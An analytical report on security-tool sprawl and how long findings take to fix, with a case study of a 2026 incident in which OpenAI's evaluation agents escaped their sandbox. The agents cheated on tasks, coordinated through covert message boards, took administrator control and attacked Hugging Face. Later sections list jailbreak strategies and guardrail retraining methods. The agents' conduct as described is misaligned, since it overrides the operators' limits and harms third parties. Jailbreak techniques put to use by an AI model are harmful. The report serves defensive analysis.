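Large organisations use many separate security tools. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Capturing the cybersecurity dividend*, a survey of 1,000 executives in 18 countries published with Palo Alto Networks, reports an average of 83 security products from 29 vendors. Netskope's *Over-Tooled, Under-Coordinated* (2026), which covers organisations with at least 2,500 employees, reports that 58 per cent run 11 or more data-security tools, 23 per cent say their tools share almost no context, and 45 per cent query six or more systems in each investigation. Respondents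 rated their view of sensitive data weakest in AI tools. In a Barracuda Networks survey of 2,000 decision-makers, covered in Security Magazine's *78% of Security Leaders Say Tool Sprawl Challenges Threat Mitigation* (2025), 53 per cent said they could not integrate their security tools. Palo Alto Networks, Netskope and Barracuda all sell security products, and none of the surveys identifies which facts were missing. Tool counts are also a poor measure of missing context, since 30 connected tools may share more than three unconnected ones.

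Mirian (2023), a security researcher who worked in the IT department of the University of California San Diego, reports that the department emailed system administrators a weekly list of machines to patch within 24 hours. The email gave the number of serious vulnerabilities on each machine but did not name them. To identify them, an administrator had to log in to Qualys, the scanning tool, and logins to such tools can be hard to get in a large organisation.

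In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) checked about 471,000 public reports that demonstrate attacks on ordinary software for components such as the software version and the steps of the attack. On average, about 30 per cent of the components were missing, and only 0.8 per cent of reports included a way to tell that the attack had worked. This omission would be especially troublesome in a report of an AI vulnerability, because two testers can disagree about whether a model's reply counts as forbidden.

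Security researchers then tried to reproduce 150 of the vulnerabilities. They reproduced 42 using the reports alone and another 76 after filling gaps and correcting errors, but did not reproduce the other 32. Excluding software setup, the work took an average of three hours when the report supplied attack code and five and a half when the tester had to carry out the attack by hand. For 27 of the 76, the researchers found the missing facts by combining several reports on the same vulnerability. These cases support the premise that one source often has information that users of another need.

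The same study gives two reasons to doubt that organisations need connected tools to solve the problem. A language model inferred missing details well enough to rescue 37 of the vulnerabilities, so rebuilding facts may be getting easier. It could do this because details such as a suitable operating system can often be guessed from public information, but the bank's system prompt on a given day cannot. Forms may also help. Reports in Bugzilla, which makes submitters fill in set fields, had 80.5 per cent of the components, compared with 22.7 per cent for Openwall, which accepts any format. A good form on the red teamer's ticket would have given the engineer most of what he needed, even if no software had been connected.

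### How much of the window this takes

The most direct figures come from surveys by companies that sell a remedy. UpGuard's *Security Teams Waste 43% of Response Time on Manual Context Gathering* (2026) is based on a survey of 400 security leaders. Its headline applies the 43 per cent to response time, but UpGuard's research director applies it to investigation time, which is only part of the response. In the fund example, confirming the finding took one of the 17 days. If the engineers spent 43 per cent of that day gathering facts, a perfect shared record would have shortened the window by less than half a day. However, UpGuard's percentage covers time spent working, and most of the delay in the bank's transfer finding came from waiting for colleagues to answer questions.

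Seemplicity's *88% of Enterprises Use AI for Security, but Only 31% Trust It* (2026) reports a survey of 300 US security leaders. Half said that security staff spend more time on coordination than on technical analysis, and 59 per cent said that security and engineering teams still negotiate who is responsible for each fix. Seemplicity sells software that assigns such tasks. A record of who owns each fix could end some of these negotiations, but only if the teams have already agreed how to divide the work.

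The health agency study has no product to promote and offers more detail. Dissanayake and colleagues examined 132 late tasks from more than four years of records and found 417 reasons for delay, about three per task:

| Reason | Share of all reasons |
|---|---|
| Poor coordination | 24.9% |
| Late information or other inputs | 16.8% |
| Complexity of the patch | 13.7% |
| Need for human expertise | 13.4% |
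| Too few people, too little equipment or time | 9.6% |
| Organisational approvals and schedules | 7.4% |
| Limits on taking services offline | 6.0% |
| Limitations of the tools | 4.6% |

Coordination and late inputs together make up 42 per cent of the reasons, but this supports the vendors' argument less than it seems to. The percentages count reasons, not days, so a two-day wait for a server list counts as much as an 11-month wait for approval. "Poor coordination" also includes hospitals that were slow to agree to downtime, and sharing technical facts would not have changed their priorities. More than half of the late tasks were in deployment, when the teams already knew which patch they wanted to install. The researchers also did not compare the late tasks with the 57 that finished on time, so coordination problems might have been just as common in those.

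The teams already had a version of the recommended remedy. They recorded tasks, owners and progress in shared spreadsheets and met every two weeks to discuss them. The spreadsheets did not prevent the delays, although they may have prevented worse ones. The teams still had no shared online record of server details, so staff waited for one another to supply them. Some people did not know who was handling a related task, and others missed information in overloaded inboxes. Missing context therefore caused some of the delay, but the study does not report how many days.

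### What happens when people get the facts

The strongest evidence that details speed up repairs comes from experiments on infected websites. Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, sent detailed notices to some affected parties, minimal notices to others and none to the rest. Within a day, 32 per cent of the sites in the detailed-notice group were clean, compared with 13 per cent of those with no notice. After 16 days the figures were 62 and 45 per cent. Minimal notices worked about as well as no notice, so the benefit came from the details. The gap between the detailed-notice and no-notice groups stayed about the same after the first day, so the details probably helped people who were ready to act and did little for the rest.

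Detailed reports also raised cleanup rates in the randomised experiment described in *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, while the sender's reputation made no detectable difference. *Remedying Web Hijacking* examined 760,935 hijackings and found that direct contact with site owners raised the likelihood of cleanup by more than 50 per cent and cut infection length by at least 62 per cent, though the owners Google could reach directly may have been more attentive to begin with. All of these studies concern messages from outsiders to people who may not have known they had a problem. A bank's engineer already has a duty to respond to a ticket, so the effect of better details could be smaller.

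At San Diego, Mirian and the security team replaced the weekly list with separate emails, each about one type of vulnerability, with instructions and an attached file of details that had previously required a Qualys login. The patching rate rose from 3 per cent to 78 per cent, but there was no control group and several things changed at once. In interviews, administrators said that the old email had been easy to ignore because it looked the same every week, so some of the gain may have come from the novelty of the new one. The interviews also revealed that some teams had permission to leave certain machines unpatched and wrongly believed that the notification system took this into account. Browsers and Zoom were patched faster than operating systems, probably because administrators could update them without taking a server offline.

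None of these projects joined a set of security tools, but the IBM survey did cover this. It found that organisations with "platformised" security detect incidents 72 days sooner on average and contain them 84 days sooner. The figures show a correlation. IBM sells consulting and security services, and Palo Alto Networks sells platforms. The researchers measured platformisation by averaging executives' own scores on four questions about the role of consolidation in strategy, how consolidated the tools were, how regularly the organisation removed outdated products, and how far it had adopted platforms. An organisation that promptly removes outdated products is probably well run in other ways, and none of the questions covered whether an engineer can see a red teamer's findings. The 72-day difference is also hard to reconcile with the median of 14 days that Mandiant's clients took to detect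 an intruder in 2025. A few very long cases, or rough estimates by the executives, may explain much of the discrepancy.

An older survey, which the Ponemon Institute ran for IBM in 2020, has similar weaknesses. Security Magazine's *Security response planning on the rise* reports that organisations with more than 50 security tools rated their ability to detect attacks at 5.83 out of 10, compared with 6.66 for the others, and their ability to respond at 5.95, compared with 6.72. Respondents were rating their own teams, and organisations with more than 50 tools may be larger or face more attacks.

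Joining records also takes work. Suppose the bank has 72 findings a year, each shared record takes half an hour to fill in, and an engineer spends five hours a week maintaining the connections between the tools. The total is 296 hours a year, or about four hours per finding, which is within the range of times Dang and colleagues' testers took to reproduce an attack. On those figures, the bank saves little labour. Joining the records might still shorten the window, because a finding can wait two days for an answer that takes five minutes to write.

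The labour of keeping records matters most when the engineers who do it are also the bottleneck. In the queueing model above, a team that can complete four findings a month and receives three completes each one, on average, a month after receiving it. If record-keeping uses 5 per cent of the team's capacity, the average rises to one and a quarter months. If the shared record instead frees 5 per cent, the average falls to about 25 days. A team can also be slow to trust a new system. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, spent over a year inside a SOC building an AI assistant for its tickets. They report better productivity and found that analysts trusted the assistant more as they shaped its behaviour to their needs.

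### Other reasons findings stay open

High-risk findings in AI applications stay open unusually often. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 penetration tests, in which hired testers attack a client's systems, at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Cobalt, which sells these tests, supplied the data and co-published the report. Clients had resolved 38 per cent of the high-risk findings from tests of AI applications, the lowest rate for any type of test, though up from 21 per cent a year earlier. The typical organisation resolved 86 per cent of its high-risk findings of all kinds. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because a few clients with large backlogs can lower the rate for AI tests without affecting the typical organisation. Many AI tests are probably also recent, so clients have had less time to fix the findings.

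Missing context could explain the low rate, but so could the lack of a known fix. For example, a client may do everything it reasonably can about a prompt injection finding and still leave it open. The rise from 21 to 38 per cent suggests that the lack of fixes was not the whole explanation, unless clients got better fixes or began to count partly mitigated findings as resolved.

Cobalt's data are also evidence against the idea that incomplete reports cause most delays. The best clients resolve half of their high-risk findings within 10 days, while the slowest tenth take 249 days. Both groups buy tests from the same company and start with a similar share of high-risk findings. The reports presumably do not differ enough in quality to explain a 25-fold gap, so most of it must come from what happens after delivery. Slow clients may be missing internal information, such as who owns the affected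 system, but the cause could equally be staffing or priorities.

Some organisations understand a finding but have little reason to act on it. *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports interviews with 24 web-hosting providers about vulnerability notifications. According to Help Net Security's *Why vulnerability reports stall inside shared hosting companies* (2025), most of the messages reached the right inbox, and providers took technical evidence seriously whoever sent it. Providers and their customers still fix only 20 to 30 per cent of the vulnerabilities. The providers' contracts usually make customers responsible for their own software, and cheap hosting plans leave no money for repairing it. Providers acted quickly on phishing and malware, which threatened other customers or created legal risk. Better reports would make little difference to findings that fall outside the providers' contracts.

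Other teams lack the capacity to keep up with new findings. More than half of the organisations in Seemplicity's survey said that findings often arrive faster than they can resolve them. Aviatrix, a cloud-security company, summarises Qualys data in which remediation work increased 6.5-fold from 2022, while the share of critical flaws still open after a week rose from 56 to 63 per cent. If engineers are already fully occupied, giving them complete records lets them finish each task sooner but does not remove the backlog.

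Analysts may also have too many alerts to notice the important ones. The median team in UpGuard's data spends 20 minutes dismissing each false alarm, so 30 false alarms a day take ten hours of work. In Netskope's survey, only 9 per cent of organisations could fully investigate nearly all of their alerts about sensitive data. Connecting tools can help by merging duplicate alerts and adding facts that identify false ones, but it can also add to the overload if the SOC starts receiving every guardrail block and every failed red-team attempt.

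Better-run organisations may be more likely to connect their tools and also faster at everything else. Cobalt's report finds that organisations with continuous, integrated testing programmes are 4.5 times more likely to resolve critical findings within three days than those that test ad hoc or for compliance. An organisation with such a programme has probably also hired enough engineers and told them that the work matters.

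Executives and practitioners report even basic facts differently. In the survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners that accompanied Cobalt's data, 57 per cent of top executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, compared with 15 per cent of practitioners. IBM, UpGuard and Seemplicity surveyed executives or security leaders, so their figures may reflect the same gap.

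### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of connected and separate tools for handling AI findings. Single cases, such as the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, can show that scattered warnings matter, but they can't show how often they matter or how much time a shared record saves.

An experiment could randomly assign new findings to three groups. The first would go through the ordinary tools. For the second, the red team would fill in a form with the same facts as a shared record, but the tools would stay separate. For the third, the tools would share a live record. If the second and third groups did equally well, the organisation would need a better form rather than a new platform. Researchers would measure the delay from when anyone in the organisation first learned of the vulnerability until repeated attacks on the live system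 had failed. They would keep unresolved findings in the analysis. To help distinguish delays caused by missing context from delays with other causes, they would also record the reason for each wait, the hours spent on upkeep, and whether a fix was known.

If the groups shared engineers, the engineers might work on the well-documented findings first and leave the others waiting longer, which would exaggerate the benefit of the shared record. Researchers could avoid this by assigning whole product teams to one arrangement, or by switching teams to the shared record on randomly chosen dates.

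The study would also need many findings. Suppose the median known window is ten days and about two-thirds of findings take between 4 and 27 days. Researchers comparing two groups would need about 33 findings in each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of the window at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and about 190 in each to detect a reduction of a quarter. With six findings a month, the invented bank could run the smaller study in 11 months, but the larger one would take more than five years. Assigning whole teams to the groups would increase the number of findings needed, so several organisations would probably have to take part.

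Organisations that refuse to randomise could still do better than a survey. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared organisations that adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff, with others over the same period. Three months after adoption, the average time to resolve an incident was 30 per cent lower than the control group's trend would predict. This method removes the effect of lasting differences between the two groups, but not of changes that coincide with adoption, such as hiring more analysts. Bono and colleagues do not claim that Copilot caused the improvement. A similar study of joined AI security tools would have the same limitation, but it could use the ticket histories that many organisations already keep.

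## Warnings held by separate teams in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and, without being instructed to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running as agents, programs that carry out tasks by issuing commands and using other software. Their tasks came from ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software, and many agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI staff had seen parts of this behaviour since May. OpenAI's August 26 technical report gives dates for the main warnings, so readers can work out how long the company took to act on each.

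### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that should have isolated them from one another and from the internet. The agents could access an internal server that supplied software packages. On May 12 one of them left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others began leaving notes too, turning the server into an improvised message board. By May 26 agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that date an internal team observed both the notes and the internet access. OpenAI has not named the team or disclosed whom it told.

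On June 27 a security monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before, but responders did not find evidence of this until July.

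Late on July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the server and crashed it. The next day responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a takeover. Over July 5 and 6 they rebuilt the server, revoked the credentials the agents had used, blocked the known route to administrator control and reported the flaw to the server's maker. Evaluations resumed on July 7. By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again, and they had a new message board later that day. About 1,200 agents used it and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. The breach lasted from July 11 to July 13.

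Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to AI agents running on an unknown model. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a new alert led OpenAI's responders to the agents, and on July 20 the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, two of which it had already replaced because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this was how OpenAI learned its own models were responsible.

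| Date | Who had the warning | What followed | Days to the breach (July 11) | Days to July 20 | Likely causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An internal team | Not disclosed | 46 | 55 | Missing context elsewhere, perhaps misjudged severity |
| June 27 | On-call responders | The evaluation continued | 14 | 23 | Misjudged severity, perhaps unclear authority |
| July 5 | Incident responders | Repairs, then a restart | 6 | 15 | Missing context, too narrow a mitigation |
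| July 17 | Staff who contacted Hugging Face | A customer's inquiry | Already over | 3 | Missing context |

The days before July 11 were what mattered for Hugging Face. As with the bank's findings, the repair time for the July 5 response depends on where the count starts. OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours later. The repair took 40 days if counted from when agents were first seen misusing the server, and agents got around it within another two days.

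### Why the tests went on

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as evidence that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI missed some signs and saw others but set them aside. Shared records can help with the first kind, but much less with the second.

The clearest case of missing context is July 5. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board. They had evidence of a hijacked server, so they repaired it, wiping the agents' messages only as a side effect. The May team had already seen the message board, as had the responders who traced the June alert. Surprisingly, the June finding did not reach the July leaders, even though both groups worked on incident response. Even a searchable list of earlier alerts about that server might have been enough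 to pass it on.

With that list, the July leaders could have seen that agents had been cooperating for weeks and had already left the sandbox at least once. They might then have kept the evaluations off until they had dealt with the agents' behaviour as well as the server. This is the strongest argument for shared context in the incident, but it isn't conclusive, because the June responders knew about the message board and still let the run continue.

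The responders had worked out which evaluation was involved and what the agents were doing with the server, so missing data probably does not explain the June decision. ExploitGym tasks require agents to attack software, and an alert about attack-like behaviour may have seemed harmless once the responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They might have judged it differently if they had known that agents had reached the internet a month earlier. OpenAI has not disclosed whether they knew.

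OpenAI also has not published how many similar alerts its staff correctly dismissed that month, so it is difficult to tell whether they were careless or made a reasonable judgement that looks bad in hindsight. The technical report says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, says "should have" instead. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than either.

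It may also have been unclear who had the authority to stop the run. The on-call staff "advised" that it could go on, which does not make clear who would have decided to stop it. OpenAI now plans clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. That suggests the old rules were vague, although the company does not attribute any particular delay to them.

In another case, executives received a warning and rejected it, so better hand-offs between teams would not have helped. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times article based partly on internal emails. Months before the breach, two employees told executives they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time.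 According to the employees, no new precautions followed. A Chinese summary of the article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), cites staff who said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions.

The repairs of July 5 and 6 failed for a more technical reason. They closed the route that responders had found, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on July 6, but about 35 hours later an agent got out through a separate flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about. In Sinha and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had fixed an instance of the vulnerability but not the class. A shared record could not have listed the second flaw, but it could have given the leaders a reason to choose a broader mitigation, such as taking the package server away from the sandboxes altogether,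 which OpenAI did after July 20. That option had a major drawback, since many research tasks need software packages. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) accepted that its new controls would slow research down.

Waiting also let a new model learn from the messages on the board, which deleting them in July could not undo. According to Willison's timeline, compiled from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, the company began training a new, highly persistent model on June 11, with access to the package server and the notes on it. The description matches the model that later led the attack. Training rewards whatever behaviour produces a good score, and OpenAI found that agents in one of the runs behind this model shared data with one another without permission more and more often as training went on. OpenAI thinks this probably made a message board a more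 obvious idea during the later evaluations. If staff had acted within 16 days of the May sighting, they could have removed the original board before that training began.

All of this happened in an environment without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's customers. There was a good reason to leave out the classifiers that block hacking, which would have spoiled a test of hacking ability. The environment also lacked the production system prompts, auto-review (in which a second model checks risky actions before the first carries them out), and the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Those monitors could have run without blocking anything, and OpenAI already used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents.

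OpenAI has since estimated the effect of the missing safeguards. In some tests, the production set-up reduced its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The company's current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and it had tuned the monitors in its retrospective reviews to recognise the behaviour in question, so an untuned monitor might have caught less. A day's notice is also short compared with the 46 days and 14 days that people at OpenAI already had. An alert in June reached the on-call staff but the run continued, so more alerts would have helped only if someone had been readier to act on them.

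The last missed chance to connect the warnings came on July 17. Hugging Face had just described a swarm of AI agents working from short-lived sandboxes, apparently built on a security research tool. OpenAI had spent July 5 and 6 cleaning up after agents in its own security tests. If the staff who wrote to Hugging Face had known about the message board and the internet access, they would have had good reason to check whether the swarm was OpenAI's. A check would have come too late to help Hugging Face, which had already shut the agents out. But the agents were still attacking OpenAI's research systems, and two days later they gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster.

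### How Hugging Face detected and contained the attack

Hugging Face had no advance warning and no access to the agents' transcripts, yet it noticed the intrusion first. Its systems use a language model to separate security signals from everyday noise, and Hugging Face says it exposed the attack by correlating several signals. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. Hugging Face's staff had to connect thousands of faint traces across several systems, according to a passage from its post-mortem quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Joining records from separate systems clearly helped to detect this attack once it was under way, but it did not find the vulnerabilities beforehand.

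Containment took longer than detection. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company's own timeline, in which the agents were inside its infrastructure for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face closed the vulnerabilities that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Some of the two days may have been waiting time, because the attack ran over a weekend and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes on any day.

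Hugging Face was only partly responsible for the attack's decline. METR found that a large share of the agents, including many of the most important coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, and it suspects that some outside process killed them. Activity had already fallen a good deal by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest. The lockout still mattered, because the remaining agents were copying Hugging Face's source code early on July 13.

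Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. With GLM-5.2, it worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it thinks would normally take days. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one.

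It would be unfair to judge OpenAI only by how much sooner Hugging Face noticed, because an intruder running commands on a production server is plainly out of place, whereas OpenAI had told its agents to attack things. The ten days in the Tom's Hardware headline run roughly from the intrusion, but OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the same day that it found the stolen credentials. Each company had evidence the other needed. OpenAI had the credentials, while Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. When the two teams compared notes on July 20, they quickly saw that they were investigating the same attack.

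### OpenAI's response and its plan

The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring, and took control of a machine in the research cluster. On July 20 responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 package repositories that the agents had used for messages, and blocked ExploitGym from running.

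Finding every copy of the models took longer. By July 23 staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but they then found another version, which was little used, and switched it off on July 29. An up-to-date inventory would have helped, as it would have helped the hypothetical bank remember its small-business app. OpenAI is building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by the type of work, agent or test.

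In its technical report, OpenAI observes that gaps often open when someone changes a system without realising that the change affects security. It wants its own AI red-team agents to keep testing whether the most important protections still hold, and it recommends overlapping controls that do not depend on one another. OpenAI also found that none of the models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The test's creators had already warned that some tasks might be impossible. Evaluation staff could have given the list of unsolved tasks to the people watching for misbehaviour, who would then have known which agents to watch most closely.

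The plan for incident response starts from the observation that misbehaving agents do not fit neatly into either a safety team's or a security team's idea of an incident. OpenAI is adding a protocol for such cases to its existing response plan, with four parts:

- severity levels that determine which behaviour staff must escalate
- a route for warnings, whether they come from automated monitors or from employees
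- a list of the teams that must take part
- rules on who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart

The behaviours that the severity levels are meant to cover include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. A team that saw what the May team saw would therefore have a rule to apply and somewhere to report it.

OpenAI also now tells responders to pause the activity behind its most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June the on-call staff let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but the new rule would require them to justify continuing. The June alert was accurate, since agents were scanning the network, but someone could still have dismissed it as a false positive because scanning is normal in a hacking test. Whether the rule would have stopped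 that run also depends on how the severity levels classify such behaviour.

The plan does less to address the failure of July 5, because none of its four parts creates a shared record of past findings. A rule on who approves a restart helps only if that person knows what earlier responders found, and METR reports that OpenAI did approve restarting the experiments on July 7. OpenAI describes the work as unfinished and has not yet published evidence that the changes have shortened its response times.

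### What METR's investigation left out

Outsiders have checked only part of this history. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents because of the volume. They answered seven agreed questions about the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, attempts at concealment, collaboration between agents, and the influence of ExploitGym. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it.

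OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, which excluded the May sighting and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The June alert and the July 5 response fell within those dates, but none of the seven questions covered what staff had known or decided. METR also did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned remediation, and did not see the company's technical report before publication. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped OpenAI validate key findings, but they were working for OpenAI.

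The public account of who knew what comes from OpenAI, apart from the emails that the New York Times viewed. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR's report does not record when the researchers learned this. If they knew at the time, the early warning had reached more people than the single internal team that OpenAI describes.

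## Turning a discovered attack into an updated guardrail

When OpenAI's responders repaired the package server in July, they closed one route out of the sandbox but not another. Guardrail engineers have the same problem if they block only the prompt a red teamer reported. They need the guardrail to detect the whole class of attack, preferably before many people have copied it. Several research groups and companies now automate much of this work in a closed loop, in which each discovered failure automatically triggers work to build, test and deploy a mitigation.

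### Learning a class of attack from one example

Attackers have publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release. As an alternative to searching for a jailbreak-proof model, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers accept that some attacks will succeed, watch for them, and quickly block all similar attacks.

One example is not enough to retrain a guardrail, so a language model writes more, a step Peng and colleagues call jailbreak proliferation. They gave a Llama model one successful jailbreak and asked it to summarise the strategy, then write a new prompt applying it to a different harmful request. They also supplied the opening words of the model's answer, which makes a refusal less likely. They made 1,000 attempts for each strategy.

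Suppose a red teamer at the invented bank gets advice on forging a payslip by asking for it as dialogue in a crime novel. The generating model would summarise the trick and use it to write prompts about laundering money or opening an account in a false name. Engineers would add harmless messages and retrain the guardrail on the mixture. Without harmless requests for help with fiction, the guardrail might learn to block every customer who mentions a novel.

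The researchers tested the idea on six attack strategies. For each, they also prepared an altered version that the defence had not seen, to imitate attackers who adapt.

| Strategy | How it works | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacking model rewrites a prompt until the target complies | Adds translation, misspellings and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a task such as completing a table or a program | Hides it in an unfinished paragraph |
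| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to add a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing | Also tells it to begin by agreeing |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Steers a conversation towards the forbidden subject over several messages | Encodes the messages |
| Cipher | Writes the request in a Caesar cipher or number codes | Uses Morse code |

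The target models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind the guardrail Llama Guard 2. The benchmark compared five defences:

- retraining the guardrail on the variants and on harmless messages
- having a language model write text-matching rules
- training a simple classifier on numerical representations of the prompts
- showing the guardrail the five most similar known attacks with each new message
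- adding protective text to the user's prompt

Retraining the guardrail worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the average success rate of new attacks more than 240-fold for the known strategies and more than 15-fold for the altered versions. Text-matching rules also did well against the known strategies but much worse against the altered ones. About 1.3 per cent of all test attacks still succeeded after retraining on the full set of generated variants, compared with 12 per cent after retraining on repeated copies of the original examples.

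Peng and colleagues measured generalisation by counting how many examples a defence needs, but they did not time the work between the first attack and the updated guardrail. They also assumed that a later check can recognise a successful attack from the model's answer. That would have been hard at Bunq, where the false login request looked harmless on its own.

Refusals of harmless messages rose only slightly, but the harmless messages used for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, so a bank whose customers write differently might see more false alarms. The altered attacks were also an easier test than real attackers would be, because the researchers chose them in advance, while a real attacker can probe the updated guardrail and keep whatever works. The paper also warns that someone who knows the method may find ways to exploit it.

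### How Sangfor updates its guardrail

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), a retraining loop that has updated a commercial guardrail since April 2026. The guardrail, which belongs to the Shenzhen company Sangfor Technologies, is a small language model that labels each conversation harmful or harmless.

A round can start with a new jailbreak technique, which Sangfor's security staff may learn about from customers, their own red-team exercises, research papers or online forums. It can also start with a harmful subject that the guardrail was never trained on, such as illegal gambling. Requests for help with such a subject are worded normally, so customers are often the first to notice them.

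SESG also searches live traffic for unfamiliar subjects. It converts each conversation *x* into a list of numbers, φ(*x*), that represents its meaning. It then finds the ten most similar conversations in the training data and calculates a novelty score:

*s*(*x*) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(φ(*x*), φ(*x*′))]

The sum runs over the ten neighbours, *x*′. The cosine is close to 1 when two conversations have similar meanings and lower when they differ, so a high score means that the training data contains nothing much like the new conversation. SESG keeps conversations whose scores exceed those of 99 per cent of the training data and groups similar ones together. Once a group has at least 30 conversations, staff decide whether it represents a new harm, a harmless change in what people talk about, or noise.

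Ming and colleagues deliberately keep this human step because without it attackers could more easily poison the training data. For example, an attacker could flood the bank's assistant with strange, abusive complaints, hoping the guardrail would learn to block all complaints.

Reviewers can be fooled too, so it helps to limit how much any one person can contribute. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail whose live policy never changes automatically, recommends recording the source of each sample and capping the number from any one source. With a cap of three messages per account, an attacker would need ten accounts to fill a group of 30. *Persona Guardrail* also keeps all variants from one attack campaign in either the data for designing a change or the data for testing it, because if they were split between the two, the guardrail could pass the test by memorising the campaign.

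After confirming a threat, Sangfor's staff give SESG a description and at least 30 examples. If the threat is a jailbreak technique, language models derive rewriting rules from the examples and apply them to ordinary harmful and harmless requests from Sangfor's collection. One technique disguised requests as classical Chinese, so its rules covered archaic vocabulary and sentence structure. If the threat is a new subject, the models write more examples about it. The harmless examples cover the same subject, so a request for help with betting might be paired with one asking how to stop gambling. This trains the guardrail to classify requests by the user's intent as well as the subject.

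Each round produces about 4,000 samples, half of them harmful. An automated step checks for malformed records, wrong labels and gaps in coverage, and sends faulty samples back for repair.

The next step focuses training on the guardrail's own errors. SESG runs the current guardrail eight times on each sample. A sample counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong even once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or lower. SESG keeps every hard sample. It also keeps one easy sample for every four hard ones on the label that the guardrail handles worse, and one for every two on the other label.

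Suppose the guardrail misses most harmful gambling requests and seldom blocks harmless ones. If 1,500 of the harmful samples and 600 of the harmless ones are hard, SESG adds 375 easy harmful samples and 300 easy harmless ones, and trains on 2,775 of the 4,000 samples.

SESG then retrains from the original base model on all the data it has kept from every round. This reduces the risk that training on a new attack erases what the model learned about an old one. If a round goes badly, Sangfor can return to the previous version.

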